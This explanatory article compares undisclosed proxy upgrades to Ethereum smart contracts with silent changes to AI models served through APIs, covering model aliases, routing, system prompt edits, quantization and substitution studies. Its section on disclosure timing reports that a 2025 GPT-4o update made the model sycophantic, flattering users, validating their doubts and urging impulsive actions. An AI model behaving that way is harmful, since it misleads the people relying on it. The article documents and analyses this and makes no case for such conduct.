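# Undisclosed changes in smart contracts and in AI models served through APIs

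## How contracts and hosted models can be changed after release

A smart contract is a program stored at a fixed address on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep in identical copies. Anyone can call the program, and it may hold money. A hosted AI model runs on a company's own machines, and customers' software sends it requests and receives answers through an API (application programming interface). People leave savings in a contract, or build a product on a model after testing it and finding it good enough. Whoever controls the contract or model can often change how it behaves afterwards without changing the address or name that people use.

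Changes to contracts are better documented publicly than changes to hosted models, because every change to a contract is recorded on the ledger. In *The Dark Side of Upgrades*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) traced 83,085 contracts whose operators had changed the code behind the address. The main block explorers (the websites most people use to read a blockchain) did not recognise 64,273 of them. Nobody outside the AI companies can make a similar count for hosted models.

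### Why a contract's code was meant to stay fixed

A contract on Ethereum, the most widely used blockchain for such programs, consists of code and stored data. The code is a set of functions, such as "deposit" and "withdraw", and the data might record who has deposited how much. The contract also has a balance, as a person's account does. Ethereum's guide, *Introduction to smart contracts*, uses the computer scientist Nick Szabo's comparison of a contract to a vending machine, where the right coins and the right button produce the snack and nobody has to trust a shopkeeper. Once a developer has deployed the contract, or placed it on the blockchain, calls to it can change its data and balance but not its code.

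That rule supports a simple argument for trust. *Not so immutable* (Salehi, Clark and Mannan, 2022) illustrates it with a user named Alice, who reads a contract's code. Because the code cannot change, the behaviour she has checked will stay the same, so she can hand over her money without knowing anything about the developer. The argument has gaps even if the code never changes. A developer can hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and most people do not read code, though they may rely on professional auditors who do.

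Code that can't be changed also can't be repaired. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in a contract known as the DAO and drained more than $60 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. *The Myth of Immutability* (Qasse, Ali and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to illustrate the drawbacks of immutability. The Ethereum Foundation proposed that the whole network override immutability for this one contract, and most of the network agreed. Participants who objected on principle kept running the unaltered ledger, which still exists as Ethereum Classic. Such overrides are not a practical way to maintain software, as Salehi and colleagues note, so developers needed a more routine method.

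### A proxy upgrade, step by step

Developers settled on leaving deployed code unchanged and changing which code runs. They usually do this with a proxy, a contract that keeps the address and the stored data but runs code held in another contract. An Ethereum instruction called DELEGATECALL lets the proxy run the other contract's code on the proxy's own data and balance. In an ordinary call, that code would work on the data of the contract that holds it. *EIP-7*, the Ethereum Improvement Proposal that introduced the instruction, gives as one reason for it that a contract could more easily store another address "as a mutable source of code".

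Suppose a savings vault sits at address A and holds 1,000 ether from 300 depositors. One of them, Dana, has 10 ether in it. The vault is a proxy, and the rules for deposits and withdrawals are in a separate contract at address B. When Dana withdraws 2 ether, this happens:

1. Dana sends a "withdraw 2" call to address A, the only address she has ever used.
2. The code at A has no withdraw function of its own. A catch-all routine, the fallback function, takes the call, reads one particular stored value, and finds the address B there.
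3. The proxy uses DELEGATECALL to run B's withdraw function. The function looks up Dana's deposit in A's data, finds 10, subtracts 2, and sends her 2 ether out of A's balance.
4. The result goes back to Dana through A.

To change the vault's rules, the administrator deploys new code at a third address, C, and then sends A a transaction that replaces the stored value B with C. The upgrade moves no ether and requires nothing from depositors. Dana's next call still goes to A, and A's data still shows her remaining 8 ether, but the code at C now determines what she can do with it. The new code might fix a bug, but it could also charge a 2% fee or let the administrator withdraw everything.

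The code deployed at A and B has not changed, although B is no longer used. The Ethereum guide *Upgrading smart contracts* distinguishes mutability from upgradeability: the program at an address cannot change, but the code that runs when people use that address can. If Alice read B before depositing, she checked the right program, but it no longer handles her money. If she had also read A closely, she would have seen that the address of the code it runs could be replaced, but not what the new code would do.

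How much this matters depends partly on who can change the stored value. OpenZeppelin's *Proxy Upgrade Pattern*, the manual for a widely used set of contract-building tools, allows for a single account, a wallet that needs several people's signatures, or an organisation whose members vote. Salehi and colleagues identified 8,225 distinct upgradeable proxies on Ethereum and found that about half were each controlled by a single ordinary account, so one person with one private key could have replaced the rules. Multi-signature wallets controlled about 14%.

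The ledger records the switch from B to C as a transaction, but the switch is harder to find, because a contract's storage is an enormous row of numbered slots and an outsider has to know which one holds the address of the code. Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *ERC-1967* therefore set a standard slot where block explorers could find the address, and recommended that a proxy also emit a public notice named "Upgraded" whenever the value changes. A developer can still use a different slot and emit nothing. Each further switch lengthens the vault's upgrade chain, the sequence of code contracts that one address has used (B, then C, then perhaps D).

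Wang and colleagues describe upgrades through DELEGATECALL as the industry's de facto standard, but some contracts that use the instruction are not simple proxies. They keep some functions of their own and run the rest from one or more replaceable contracts. Developers can also write a contract so that an administrator can adjust a number, such as a fee or an interest rate. A user would notice if a fee rose from 0.1% to 5%, but the address would still be running the same code, so a count of upgrades would not include the change.

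### One request to a hosted model

Suppose an insurance company's software sends customers' letters to an AI model and receives summaries. Each request contains a letter, an instruction, and an identifier, which is the name of the model that should answer. In this example, the identifier is harbor-2, an invented name.

The company that receives the request may be a first-party provider, which serves its own models (such as OpenAI or Anthropic), or a host, which serves models made by others (such as Together AI or Groq). An endpoint is one model offered by one company under one name. For example, Together AI and Groq both offer gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and run. A customer can therefore choose between two endpoints for the same model, and the two may behave differently.

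Harbor-2's answers come from a series of components that together make up the served model, though the insurer thinks of it as a single thing. The company can change most of these components without changing the model's name.

**The identifier.** Some identifiers are snapshots, which the provider says will always refer to the same model. Others are aliases, which the provider may point at a newer model at any time, much as the vault's administrator replaced B with C. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that the alias claude-sonnet-4-5, for instance, points to the most recent dated snapshot of that version. Google swaps the model behind its "latest" names with every new release. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company introduced the name chat-latest in late May 2026 and moved it to an updated model three times by early October. Customers who choose a name containing "latest"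 should expect such changes, but if harbor-2 is an alias, the insurer may not expect them, because nothing in the name indicates that the model can change.

When a request is sent to a hosted model, a router decides which machines will handle it and, in some products, which model. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described a rule for the ChatGPT application under which the router could send a conversation that showed signs of acute distress to a different model from the one the user had selected. Users could still ask ChatGPT which model was active. API customers have less information. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) surveyed nine first-party providers and seven hosts and found none that reported in its API responses which route a request had taken.

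Before a model reads the user's input, it usually receives a system prompt, which contains standing instructions about tone, length and permitted subjects. Customers write much of this text when they use an API, whereas the provider writes it in a finished application. A small edit can have unforeseen effects. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, telling the model to "keep final responses to 100 words or less", along with a similar limit on the text between steps. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, according to InfoQ (2026), but broader tests later measured a 3% drop in quality on two models. Anthropic concluded that the line, combined with other prompt changes, had hurt the tool's coding, and removed it four days after adding it.

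The weights are the billions of numbers that training produced, and they are what most people mean by "the model". A provider can train them further without changing the model's name. It can also store the same weights less precisely, a technique called quantization, which saves memory and money but rounds every weight a little and so can change the model's answers. Together AI states that its gpt-oss-120b endpoint serves the model in a compact format called MXFP4, while Abraham and Bucknall found that Groq does not disclose the precision of its endpoint for the same model.

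**Sampling and effort.** A model computes a probability for every candidate for the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the sampling settings determine how the system picks among them. Many recent models also work through a problem at length before answering, and the company sets the default length of this thinking. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened two of the thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. The same update mistakenly lowered a third setting, for users who wanted extended thinking, which OpenAI restored on 4 February. The model's name stayed the same throughout.

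**Filters.** Separate programs may screen the letter on its way in and the summary on its way out, and block either. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default to the OpenAI models it hosts, but Abraham and Bucknall found that OpenAI's own API does not. The same request can therefore get an answer from one company and a refusal from the other. During long tasks with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI also runs checks that can stop a conversation for review.

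**Hardware and supporting software.** A hosted model runs on particular chips, using software that translates its arithmetic for them and converts inputs such as images into a form it can use. Anthropic serves Claude on three hardware platforms. InfoQ (2025) reported that three infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. One of them, a routing fault, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. A repair can change behaviour as much as a fault can. OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 25 September 2026 without changing either model's name, and advised customers who send images to run their evaluations again.

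Several of these cases occurred in applications and may not have affected API customers. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* describes the April system prompt edit and two other faults in the tool, and reports Anthropic's statement that the API itself was unaffected. A programmer using Claude Code and an insurer calling the same model directly could therefore have had different experiences in the same week. The image bug, however, also affected API customers.

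A snapshot is the most stable kind of model name, but it protects the insurer against only some of this. Anthropic promises to keep a snapshot's weights fixed, but warns that the router, the safety classifiers (its filters) and the sampling logic can change, and that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

Dana and the insurer each relied on a single check, their own or somebody else's. Each now depends on a party that can change the vault or the model without changing its address or name. To detect a change, Dana can use a public ledger, if she knows which of its slots to read. The insurer has only the answers it receives and whatever the company chooses to publish.

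## What it means to disclose a change

When the people in charge of a contract or a model say that they disclosed a change, they may mean any of five things:

1. A record of the change exists somewhere.
2. An ordinary user can find the record.
3. People can read the new version and understand what it does.
4. Someone states what changed and why.
5. People hear about the change before it takes effect.

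Each of these can be true while the next is false. Suppose the administrator of Dana's savings vault points address A at new code. The ledger records the switch, but Dana's block explorer may miss it if the vault stores the new code's address in a non-standard slot. Even if the explorer shows the new address, C, the ledger holds only bytecode there, which is written for machines. Dana's auditor will struggle to read it unless the developer also publishes the source code. From the source code, the auditor can see that withdrawals now cost 2%, but not what the fee is for. The administrator might explain the fee on a website, but not until the day after it takes effect.

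The developers of Polygon, another blockchain that runs smart contracts, learned of a flaw in a core contract on 3 December 2021, and most of the network had installed the fix by the morning of 5 December. Polygon's code is open source, so a specialist could have read the fix, but Polygon did not explain it until 29 December, in *All You Need to Know About the Recent Network Upgrade* (2021), which says the upgrade had to happen "without attracting too much attention".

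Disclosure of a change to harbor-2, the model that summarises the insurer's letters, can fall short at the same points. The provider might record which model answered each request, but in a technical log that few customers open. In February 2026 a user of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, opened such a log after the tool became slower and felt different. According to the user's post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), the log listed gpt-5.2-2025-12-11 as the model that answered. One person's log is weak evidence of how often this happens, but most users would never have checked the log.

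Knowing a model's name does not let the insurer read the model. Many providers keep their weights private, and even published weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read the way an auditor reads source code. A system prompt is readable, but if the provider published harbor-2's, the insurer could see a new line about brevity and still not know why the provider added it.

Explanations of model changes can come late too. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later, and on 2 May it published a long explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Public code can partly make up for a missing explanation of a contract change, but a model's customers cannot read the model and depend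 almost entirely on the company's explanation.

### What counts as a silent update

Abraham and Bucknall gave the term "silent update" three slightly different meanings in August 2026. Their abstract describes changes made without public disclosure, a new version number or a fresh evaluation. The body of the paper defines a silent update as a change that "materially affects user-facing behavior" without corresponding disclosure. When scoring providers, they dropped the word "materially" and asked whether any disclosure links the change to a named version and an effective date.

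A release note that lists "improved personality" without a version might pass as disclosure under the body definition, but it fails the scoring definition. A usable combination of the definitions is that a silent update is a change to a served model that affects its behaviour and has no public link to a named version and date, though some cases are hard to classify this way.

A provider's general warning that an alias will move to new models does not disclose any particular move. Customers who use Google's "latest" names know that the model can change, but the warning does not tell them when it has. By contrast, the release notes of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, record ten releases over nineteen months behind the single name deepseek-chat. Abraham and Bucknall use that name as a leading example of the problem, but by their own scoring definition those moves were not silent, even though the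 name was unstable.

An accidental fault can be a silent update, because the definition does not require intent. During the Claude faults of August and September 2025, InfoQ reported, Anthropic insisted that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. This addresses suspicions about motive, but users were still getting worse answers under the same model name. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the company admitted that it had not noticed the faults at first, so it could not have announced them then. Its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), announced on 12 September that it had found the causes, and a technical report followed by 17 September. It seems best to count the faults as silent updates until Anthropic described and dated them, though the later report does not change what customers knew in August.

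**A new filter on the same weights.** Abraham and Bucknall say explicitly that an undisclosed change to a safety classifier counts. Partial disclosures are harder to judge. OpenAI warned in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that people doing security work might feel the effects of its automated monitors "while we calibrate our policies and classifiers". It also shows some users a notice when a safety check delays their request. The warning gives no date for any particular recalibration, and each notice covers only one user's request, so the insurer could not learn from either that the filter became stricter on 3 March.

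OpenAI routinely tries new models on a small number of users, and it did so before the GPT-4o update. Suppose harbor-2's provider tries a new model on 5% of traffic, and the insurer sends 2,000 letters a day. If the provider picks requests at random, about 100 letters a day go to the new model. If it picks customers at random, there is a 5% chance that all 2,000 do. Behaviour has changed for anyone in the trial, so the definition applies. But one name now covers two models at once, so a proper disclosure would have to give the share of traffic as well as the version and date.

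Wang and colleagues found a contract that stores one code address in the standard slot, where Etherscan reads it, and the address of the code it actually runs in a different slot. They treat this as deception. A comment in the contract's code gives a milder reason, that the standard slot is there so that Etherscan "picks up the interface". In either case, the ledger records the exact time of any upgrade and the address of the new code, so the version and date are literally public. Abraham and Bucknall, writing about AI, count only what an outsider can see in public documentation, terms of service and standard API access. An equivalent rule for contracts would count only what an ordinary explorer shows, and by that rule the upgrade is undisclosed.

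### Drift, substitution and chance

A silent update is easy to confuse with drift, which is a measured change over time in the answers given under one identifier, whatever the cause. Drift can also follow an announced change to the model an alias points to, and a silent update can produce no drift if the test prompts miss what changed.

Substitution means serving a different model from the one advertised and billed. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists possible substitutes, including a smaller model from the same family, a quantized copy and a fine-tuned variant. The obvious motive is to save money, but a provider may also reroute requests because the advertised model is overloaded. The paper writes P(y|x) for the probability of answer y to prompt x, and calls a provider honest if P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x), where "spec" is the advertised model. Testing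 for an update instead means comparing P_actual at two times, such as Monday and Friday. A host that has served a cheaper model since its first day has therefore made a substitution but no update. If it served the advertised model until Wednesday and then switched without saying so, it has made both a substitution and an undisclosed update.

A dishonest substitution and a well-meant trial can look identical from outside, although they differ in what the provider promised. Cai and colleagues describe a dishonest provider that sends only some requests to the cheaper model, so customers see the mixture p·P_spec + (1 − p)·P_alt. A well-meant trial on 5% of traffic gives the same formula with p = 0.95.

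Chance is the last source of confusion. Because of sampling, an unchanged model can give two different answers to the same question. Companies also find it hard to tell this kind of variation from a real change. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that complaints about the company's programming tool in March 2026 were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. One of the causes was a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn after a session had been idle for an hour. The bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test.

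### Who decides what is material

At present the provider decides whether to disclose a change, usually before it knows the effect. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update, because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle". Its standard evaluations looked good and the trial users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had said the behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI later promised to communicate its updates to ChatGPT's models "whether 'subtle' or not". On the same page, however, it says it will try to announce subtle changes that can "meaningfully" change how people use ChatGPT, so it would still have to judge which subtle changes qualify.

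Customers would also disagree about which changes need to be disclosed. If summaries grow from 100 words to 120, most customers will not care, but the insurer's software may cut off the last sentence of each summary.

To replace the single word "material", Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers:

- A capability trigger would require a full re-evaluation when benchmark scores or refusals shift past a set threshold, or when a dangerous capability appears.
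- A drift trigger would require updated documentation when answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move too far.
- A component trigger would require a log entry, within a fixed time, whenever the provider changes a part such as the system prompt, a filter, the routing or the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.

The component trigger looks the most useful, because it doesn't require anyone to predict a change's effect. It would have covered the word limits in Claude Code's system prompt, whose harm Anthropic's early tests did not detect. It would probably not have covered the GPT-4o update, which came from further training, because the list of components does not include weights. Adding them would be a simple fix. Without it, disclosure of the update would have depended on the two triggers based on measurement, and test prompts that ignored sycophancy would have missed the problem,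 as OpenAI's tests did. Abraham and Bucknall concede that their thresholds are only illustrative, that someone still has to choose which behaviours matter, and that providers could tune their models to the test prompts. They also expect resistance, since fixed rules raise costs and reduce providers' freedom to make changes quietly.

### The case for saying nothing

Some developers openly defend not disclosing some changes. The team behind Geth, a program that many computers on the Ethereum network run, reserves the right to ship security fixes without mentioning them. Geth's *Vulnerability disclosure* explains that operators take weeks or months to install a new version, and that announcing an important fix invites attacks on those who have not installed it yet.

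Polygon cited this policy in 2021 for a flaw that could have let an attacker take more than 9.2 billion of its MATIC tokens, worth over $24 billion according to The Block's *'Critical' Polygon bug put $24 billion in tokens at risk* (2021). Keeping quiet stops only attackers who would have learned of a flaw from the notice, and it did not prevent a theft in this case. By Polygon's own timeline, a thief began taking tokens on the afternoon of 4 December, about seven hours before the team alerted the operators who had to install the fix on the main network. A second well-meaning researcher reported the flaw that evening. The thief took 801,601 tokens, worth roughly $2 million at The Block's price, and the Polygon foundation bore the loss.

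Silence about a security fix can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. In July 2020 a researcher reported a flaw that could make Geth disagree with other Ethereum software about the result of a transaction. Geth's developers fixed it in a new release, but many operators stayed on older ones. In November a transaction triggered the flaw, and the computers running those older releases split off from the network. Ethereum Foundation's *Geth security release* (2020) says that the split also knocked out Infura, a service many applications relied on to reach Ethereum. ForkLog reported that James Prestwich, founder of the company Summa, argued that Geth's developers should have warned users. An operator who doesn't know that a release fixes a serious flaw has less reason to install it quickly. When the developers of Bitcoin Core, the main software for running Bitcoin, introduced a disclosure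 policy, they said that years of poor disclosure had led many users to think the program never had bugs.

The usual compromise is to delay disclosure. Since November 2020, Geth's developers have promised to reveal after four to eight weeks that a release contained a security fix, and to publish the details four to eight weeks after that. Developers can also warn users without giving the details. For another flaw that November, the Ethereum Foundation told users a day ahead that a release was coming, so they could prepare without learning how to exploit the flaw. Some contracts include a timelock, which gives users advance warning by delaying an upgrade before it takes effect.

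Somebody still has to set the length of the delay, and if no outside party knows about the flaw, the developer can delay for as long as it likes. In 2024 Niklas Gögge and a colleague reported a flaw in btcd, another program for running Bitcoin, that let an attacker split its users from the network at almost no cost. They had agreed with the maintainer to publish on 23 September. In *Non-disclosure of a consensus bug in btcd* (2024), they say they then faced repeated requests for more time, with "increasingly tenuous justifications". They published anyway. A reply from the maintainers' side, in the forum thread of the same name, called three months after the patch too soon and said they had wanted six.

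Geth's argument applies only partly to hosted models. It depends on the delay between releasing a fix and thousands of strangers installing it, and a model provider has little such delay. OpenAI took around 24 hours to fully withdraw the GPT-4o update across its whole service. That might justify holding back a notice for a day or so, but it is a poor reason never to publish one. Filters are a partial exception, since exact details of what they catch could help people evade them even after a fix. A provider could still publish the date of the change without those details.

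Two other arguments for silence are that most changes are trivial and that people stop reading constant notices. The GPT-4o case weakens the first, because OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have produced the sycophancy together. The second has better support. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code, explained why in a message inside the product, and later added notices at startup. Most users kept the new default, even as complaints grew that the tool felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. Some of those users may have been content with faster answers, so this doesn't prove that they ignored the notices. But the worry about unread notices applies to messages pushed at everyone. A dated public log interrupts nobody, and the insurer can consult it when its summaries start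 to look different.

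## How much of contract upgrading the public can see

The ledger already holds a dated log of every contract's upgrades, but few people read it directly. Wang and colleagues rebuilt that log for the Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain (BSC) blockchains and checked how much of it appeared on the websites that people do read. Most of it was missing, but the headline figure of 77% should be treated with caution because much of it probably comes from thousands of copies of the same few contracts.

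### How Wang and colleagues counted upgrades

The count covers the first 18 million blocks (batches of transactions) of Ethereum and the first 32 million of BSC. The researchers first searched transaction traces, which list every call one contract made to another during a transaction, for contracts that had used DELEGATECALL to run code from at least two different addresses. This step would exclude Dana's savings vault if it had only ever run the code at B.

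A contract can run code from two addresses without having been upgraded, so the researchers next analysed the bytecode to see where each contract got those addresses. Some contracts have the address written into their own code, where nobody can change it. Others take it from the caller, who therefore chooses the code instead of the administrator. The researchers kept only the 830,387 contracts that read the address from their own storage, and called these upgradeable.

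Finally, they recorded every address change in the relevant storage slots. The address had changed at least once in 83,085 contracts, about 10%. Many contracts had used the same addresses in the same order, so there were only 20,902 different upgrade chains.

This method works even if developers follow no standard, emit no notice and publish no source code, but it misses some upgrades. For instance, a contract can keep its code addresses in a lookup table, and the researchers could not find every entry without knowing all the keys. They also left out upgrades that don't use DELEGATECALL, so the true number of upgraded contracts is probably higher.

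### What the public tools showed

Etherscan and BscScan, the main explorers for Ethereum and BSC, did not recognise 64,273 of the 83,085 upgraded contracts (77%). They showed only part of the code in use for another 724 and the wrong code for 319. UpgradeHub, a website that tracks upgrades, had no upgrade chain for 78,644 contracts (95%) and an incomplete one for 1,680, leaving about 2,800 (3%) with a full history.

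These figures measure the coverage of three public tools. They don't show whether developers told anyone about their upgrades, because Wang and colleagues did not count blog posts, forum threads or messages to users. Dana's vault would be among the 64,273 if Etherscan failed to recognise it, even if the team had announced the move from B to C a week ahead. A vault that Etherscan recognised would count as a success even if nobody explained what the new code was for.

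SolidlyProxy, described earlier, shows how an explorer can mislead its users. Suppose the standard slot holds address X and a second slot, labelled LOGIC, holds address Y. The contract's Etherscan page lists X as the code behind the contract, and visitors can read that code, but transactions run the code at Y. If the administrator later replaces Y with Z, the page still shows X. A careful reader could discover this from SolidlyProxy's source code, where a comment describes the second slot as the actual logic, but most people use an explorer to avoid reading source code.

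Wang and colleagues attribute the gaps mainly to the variety of upgrade methods. The tools look for a standard proxy that points to a single code contract, but the researchers found code addresses in 196 different storage locations. Only 24,955 of the upgraded contracts (30%) follow ERC-1967 or ERC-1822, a similar standard that uses a different storage location.

This explanation fits Ethereum, where about 56,000 upgraded contracts follow neither standard and Etherscan missed 53,091. It doesn't fit BSC, where 15,796 of the 17,889 upgraded contracts follow one of the standards but BscScan still missed 11,182. Only about 2,100 upgraded contracts on BSC follow neither standard, so at least 9,000 of the contracts BscScan missed must have kept the code address in a standard slot.

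A likely reason is that someone has to start the explorer's check by hand. According to Etherscan's help page *Proxy Contracts*, a contract that contains DELEGATECALL gets a button on its page, and a visitor has to click it, run a check and save the result before a "Read as Proxy" view appears. StakeWise, a service built on vault contracts, tells its users to do this in its guide *verify vault contract*. If nobody does, even a standard proxy could stay unlabelled. Missing source code may also contribute, since *Proxion* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2024) describes Etherscan's proxy detection as limited to contracts whose developers have published it. A more recent Etherscan help page says that the site detects and labels several types of proxy, so its coverage may have improved since the count.

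### Counting upgrade chains instead of addresses

Counting addresses can exaggerate how many separate changes the public missed. On Ethereum, 65,196 upgraded contracts share 7,123 upgrade chains. The overlap is greatest among the 55,579 contracts that keep the code address in a simple slot, such as slot 0. They share 750 chains, an average of 74 contracts per chain. Wang and colleagues give wallets as a typical case, because many wallet contracts run the same code.

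Copying on this scale is normal on Ethereum. Jin, Liu and Monperrus (2025) found in *On-Chain Analysis of Smart Contract Dependency Risks on Ethereum* that 11 deployers had created half of the 41 million live contracts. Most of the leading deployers were themselves contracts that create other contracts automatically. Chen and colleagues found 19.6 million live proxies but only 96,420 distinct versions of their code, and copies of three versions made up 42% of the proxies.

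Etherscan relies on standards, which suggests that it mostly missed contracts with simple slots. If so, its 53,091 misses might represent only about 750 upgrade chains, roughly a tenth of the Ethereum total, compared with 81% when counted by address. This is an inference, because the published totals don't show which upgrade chains the explorers missed.

BSC has 13,779 upgrade chains, but BscScan recognised only 6,707 upgraded contracts there. Even if each of those contracts belonged to a different upgrade chain, 7,072 upgrade chains (51%) would have no recognised contract. Those alone make up a third of the upgrade chains across both blockchains. UpgradeHub had any history for only 4,441 contracts, so by the same reasoning it lacked at least 78% of the upgrade chains across both blockchains.

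Cloned wallets therefore probably inflate the Ethereum figure a great deal, but they can't explain the results for BSC or UpgradeHub. The 77% is still a fair measure of what owners would see, because someone who looks up their own wallet and finds no sign of an upgrade is no better off if 73 other people have the same problem. The upgrade chains are a better guide to how many separate decisions to change code went unseen. Neither count reflects how much money each contract held.

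No later study seems to have repeated the comparison with explorers. *USCSA* (Li and Li, 2025) examined 3,546 vulnerabilities in upgradeable contracts, but it tested a tool that detects flaws introduced by upgrades.

### Why other studies find fewer upgrades

Several other teams have measured how often upgradeable contracts change and found rates well below 10%. In *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 57,118 open-source proxies from eight blockchains, but they searched for upgrades only on Ethereum, where they could read the code addresses of 32,186 proxies. Of these, 583 had changed their code, a rate of 1.8%. This rate applies only to proxies with a public function, implementation(), that returns the current code address.

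*Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (Qasse, Hamdaqa and Jónsson, 2024) reports a search of the Ethereum ledger for nine kinds of upgrade notice. Of 1.3 million upgradeable proxies, 4,397 (0.34%) had such notices. A contract that changed its code without emitting one of the nine would count as never upgraded. This may be why the search found no upgrades among ERC-1822 proxies, whereas Wang and colleagues found that 51 of the 55 ERC-1822 contracts in their Ethereum sample had changed code.

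The closest independent check on the 83,085 comes from Chen and colleagues. Their tool runs each contract in a simulation and checks whether it passes an unfamiliar call on to other code, so it needs neither source code nor past transactions. It then searches the history of the storage slot for earlier code addresses. By the end of October 2023 it had found 51,925 upgraded proxies on Ethereum, compared with the 65,196 upgraded contracts Wang and colleagues found over nearly the same period. Chen and colleagues used a narrower definition of a proxy and excluded contracts that no longer exist, so a somewhat lower count is expected.

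The reported upgrade rate is only 0.3%, but 89% of the proxies counted are minimal clones, which nobody can upgrade because their code address is fixed. Without them, the rate is about 2.4%.

| Study | Upgraded | Counted among | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 83,085 | 830,387 contracts that had run code from several addresses and keep the address in storage | 10% |
| Liu and colleagues | 583 | 32,186 open-source proxies with a readable code address | 1.8% |
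| Qasse and colleagues | 4,397 | 1.3 million upgradeable proxies, counting only upgrades with a known notice | 0.34% |
| Chen and colleagues | 51,925 | 19.6 million live proxies, including fixed clones | 0.3% |
| The same, without fixed clones | 51,925 | 2.1 million live proxies | 2.4% |

The 10% is high largely because Wang and colleagues began by keeping only contracts that had run code from at least two addresses, which removed most of the contracts that had never changed. The effect is clearest for ERC-1967 proxies on Ethereum, where 9,108 of the 16,808 in their sample (54%) had changed code. Chen and colleagues counted 196,688 ERC-1967 proxies on Ethereum, and dividing 9,108 by that number gives about 5%. This comparison is rough because it mixes two datasets, but it suggests that the studies differ much less in the number of upgrades than in the denominator.

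The number of proxies depends on the definition. In *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum*, Ebrahimi, Adams and colleagues (2025) classed 14.2% of the contracts on Ethereum up to September 2022 as proxies, and judged that 32.2% of those allowed upgrades. For a date thirteen months later, Chen and colleagues put proxies at 54.2% of live contracts. Their count included proxies that nobody had ever used, and developers had deployed millions more in the meantime.

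The 77% is a share of the contracts that changed, so a low upgrade rate doesn't affect it. A low rate only means that a randomly chosen proxy is unlikely to have past upgrades that the public could miss.

### Whether anyone can read the new code

Even when an explorer shows the address of the new code, the source code is often missing. Chen and colleagues found that fewer than 20% of live Ethereum contracts had published source code, and that about 90% of proxies lacked it.

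Cloning distorts these figures too. A minimal clone contains less than 100 bytes of code and only passes calls to other code, so its missing source hides very little as long as that other code is public. Popular contracts are also much more likely than average to have public source code. Yang, Yaish and colleagues (2025) found in *Insecurity Through Obscurity* that only about 15% of the 50,000 Ethereum contracts with the most transactions were closed-source. That figure is probably more useful than 80% or 90% to someone deciding where to put their savings.

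Outsiders can learn much more about an upgrade when the contract's source code is available. Qasse and colleagues compared successive versions of contracts and tried to classify each change as a bug fix, a change in features or a saving in transaction costs. Across all versions, 62.5% of the changes fell into a residual "other" category. Where source code was available, only about 27% did, while about 32% added or removed features and 23% fixed vulnerabilities. These categories come from automated comparisons of code, so they describe what changed better than why.

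Contracts with published source code may not be typical, however. After removing exact duplicates, *SCDBench* (2026), a test of tools that turn bytecode back into source code, found that the median contract deployed on Ethereum was 2,100 bytes long, against 6,831 bytes for those with published source. Studies that rely on source code, such as the one by Liu and colleagues, therefore tend to examine larger programs than most of those on Ethereum.

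Some developers keep their source code private to protect a trading strategy or to make attacks harder. Attacks have become a more pressing worry because language models can search published code for flaws. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) addresses this threat. But hiding the source doesn't stop a capable attacker from studying the bytecode. Yang and colleagues built a tool to do this and ran it on 6,554 closed-source trading bots. It flagged 1,046 as vulnerable and produced working exploits for 394, with potential losses of $10.6 million. Ordinary depositors have no such tool, so keeping source code private probably hides more from them than from attackers.

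### What upgrades have cost

Wang and colleagues also collected 37 security incidents connected with upgradeable contracts and put the total losses at more than $400 million. That total appears to include $110 million that people got back after an upgrade froze it for a week at Aave, a lending service. Without that money, the losses with a dollar figure add up to only about $350 million.

More than half of the $350 million comes from two incidents in 2017 involving contracts from Parity. In the larger one, which cost $155 million, an attacker took control of a code contract that nobody had initialised and destroyed it, locking up the money in every contract that depended on it. In the other, which cost $34 million, anyone could run a setup function again and become the owner. Upgradeable contracts need these separate setup steps, so making a contract upgradeable creates a risk of such flaws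 even if nobody ever upgrades it.

The list of 37 incidents also omits Euler Finance, where a newly added vulnerable function led to a loss of $200 million in 2023, according to Liu and colleagues. Wang and colleagues accept that they may have missed some incidents, particularly small ones, but including Euler would have raised their total for losses by about half.

Some of the losses came from simple mistakes in new code. An upgrade to the SafeMoon token added a function that created new tokens and was meant only for approved accounts. The developers put a "not" in front of the approval check, so every account except the approved ones could use the function, and the loss was about $8 million.

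Pike Finance lost money twice within days in April 2024. After the first theft, of about $300,000, its team upgraded the contract to fix the flaw. According to Liu and colleagues, the fix added variables that shifted the layout of the stored data, so the new code could no longer locate the value recording that setup was complete. An attacker used this to gain administrator rights, installed a malicious version of the contract and took another $1.6 million.

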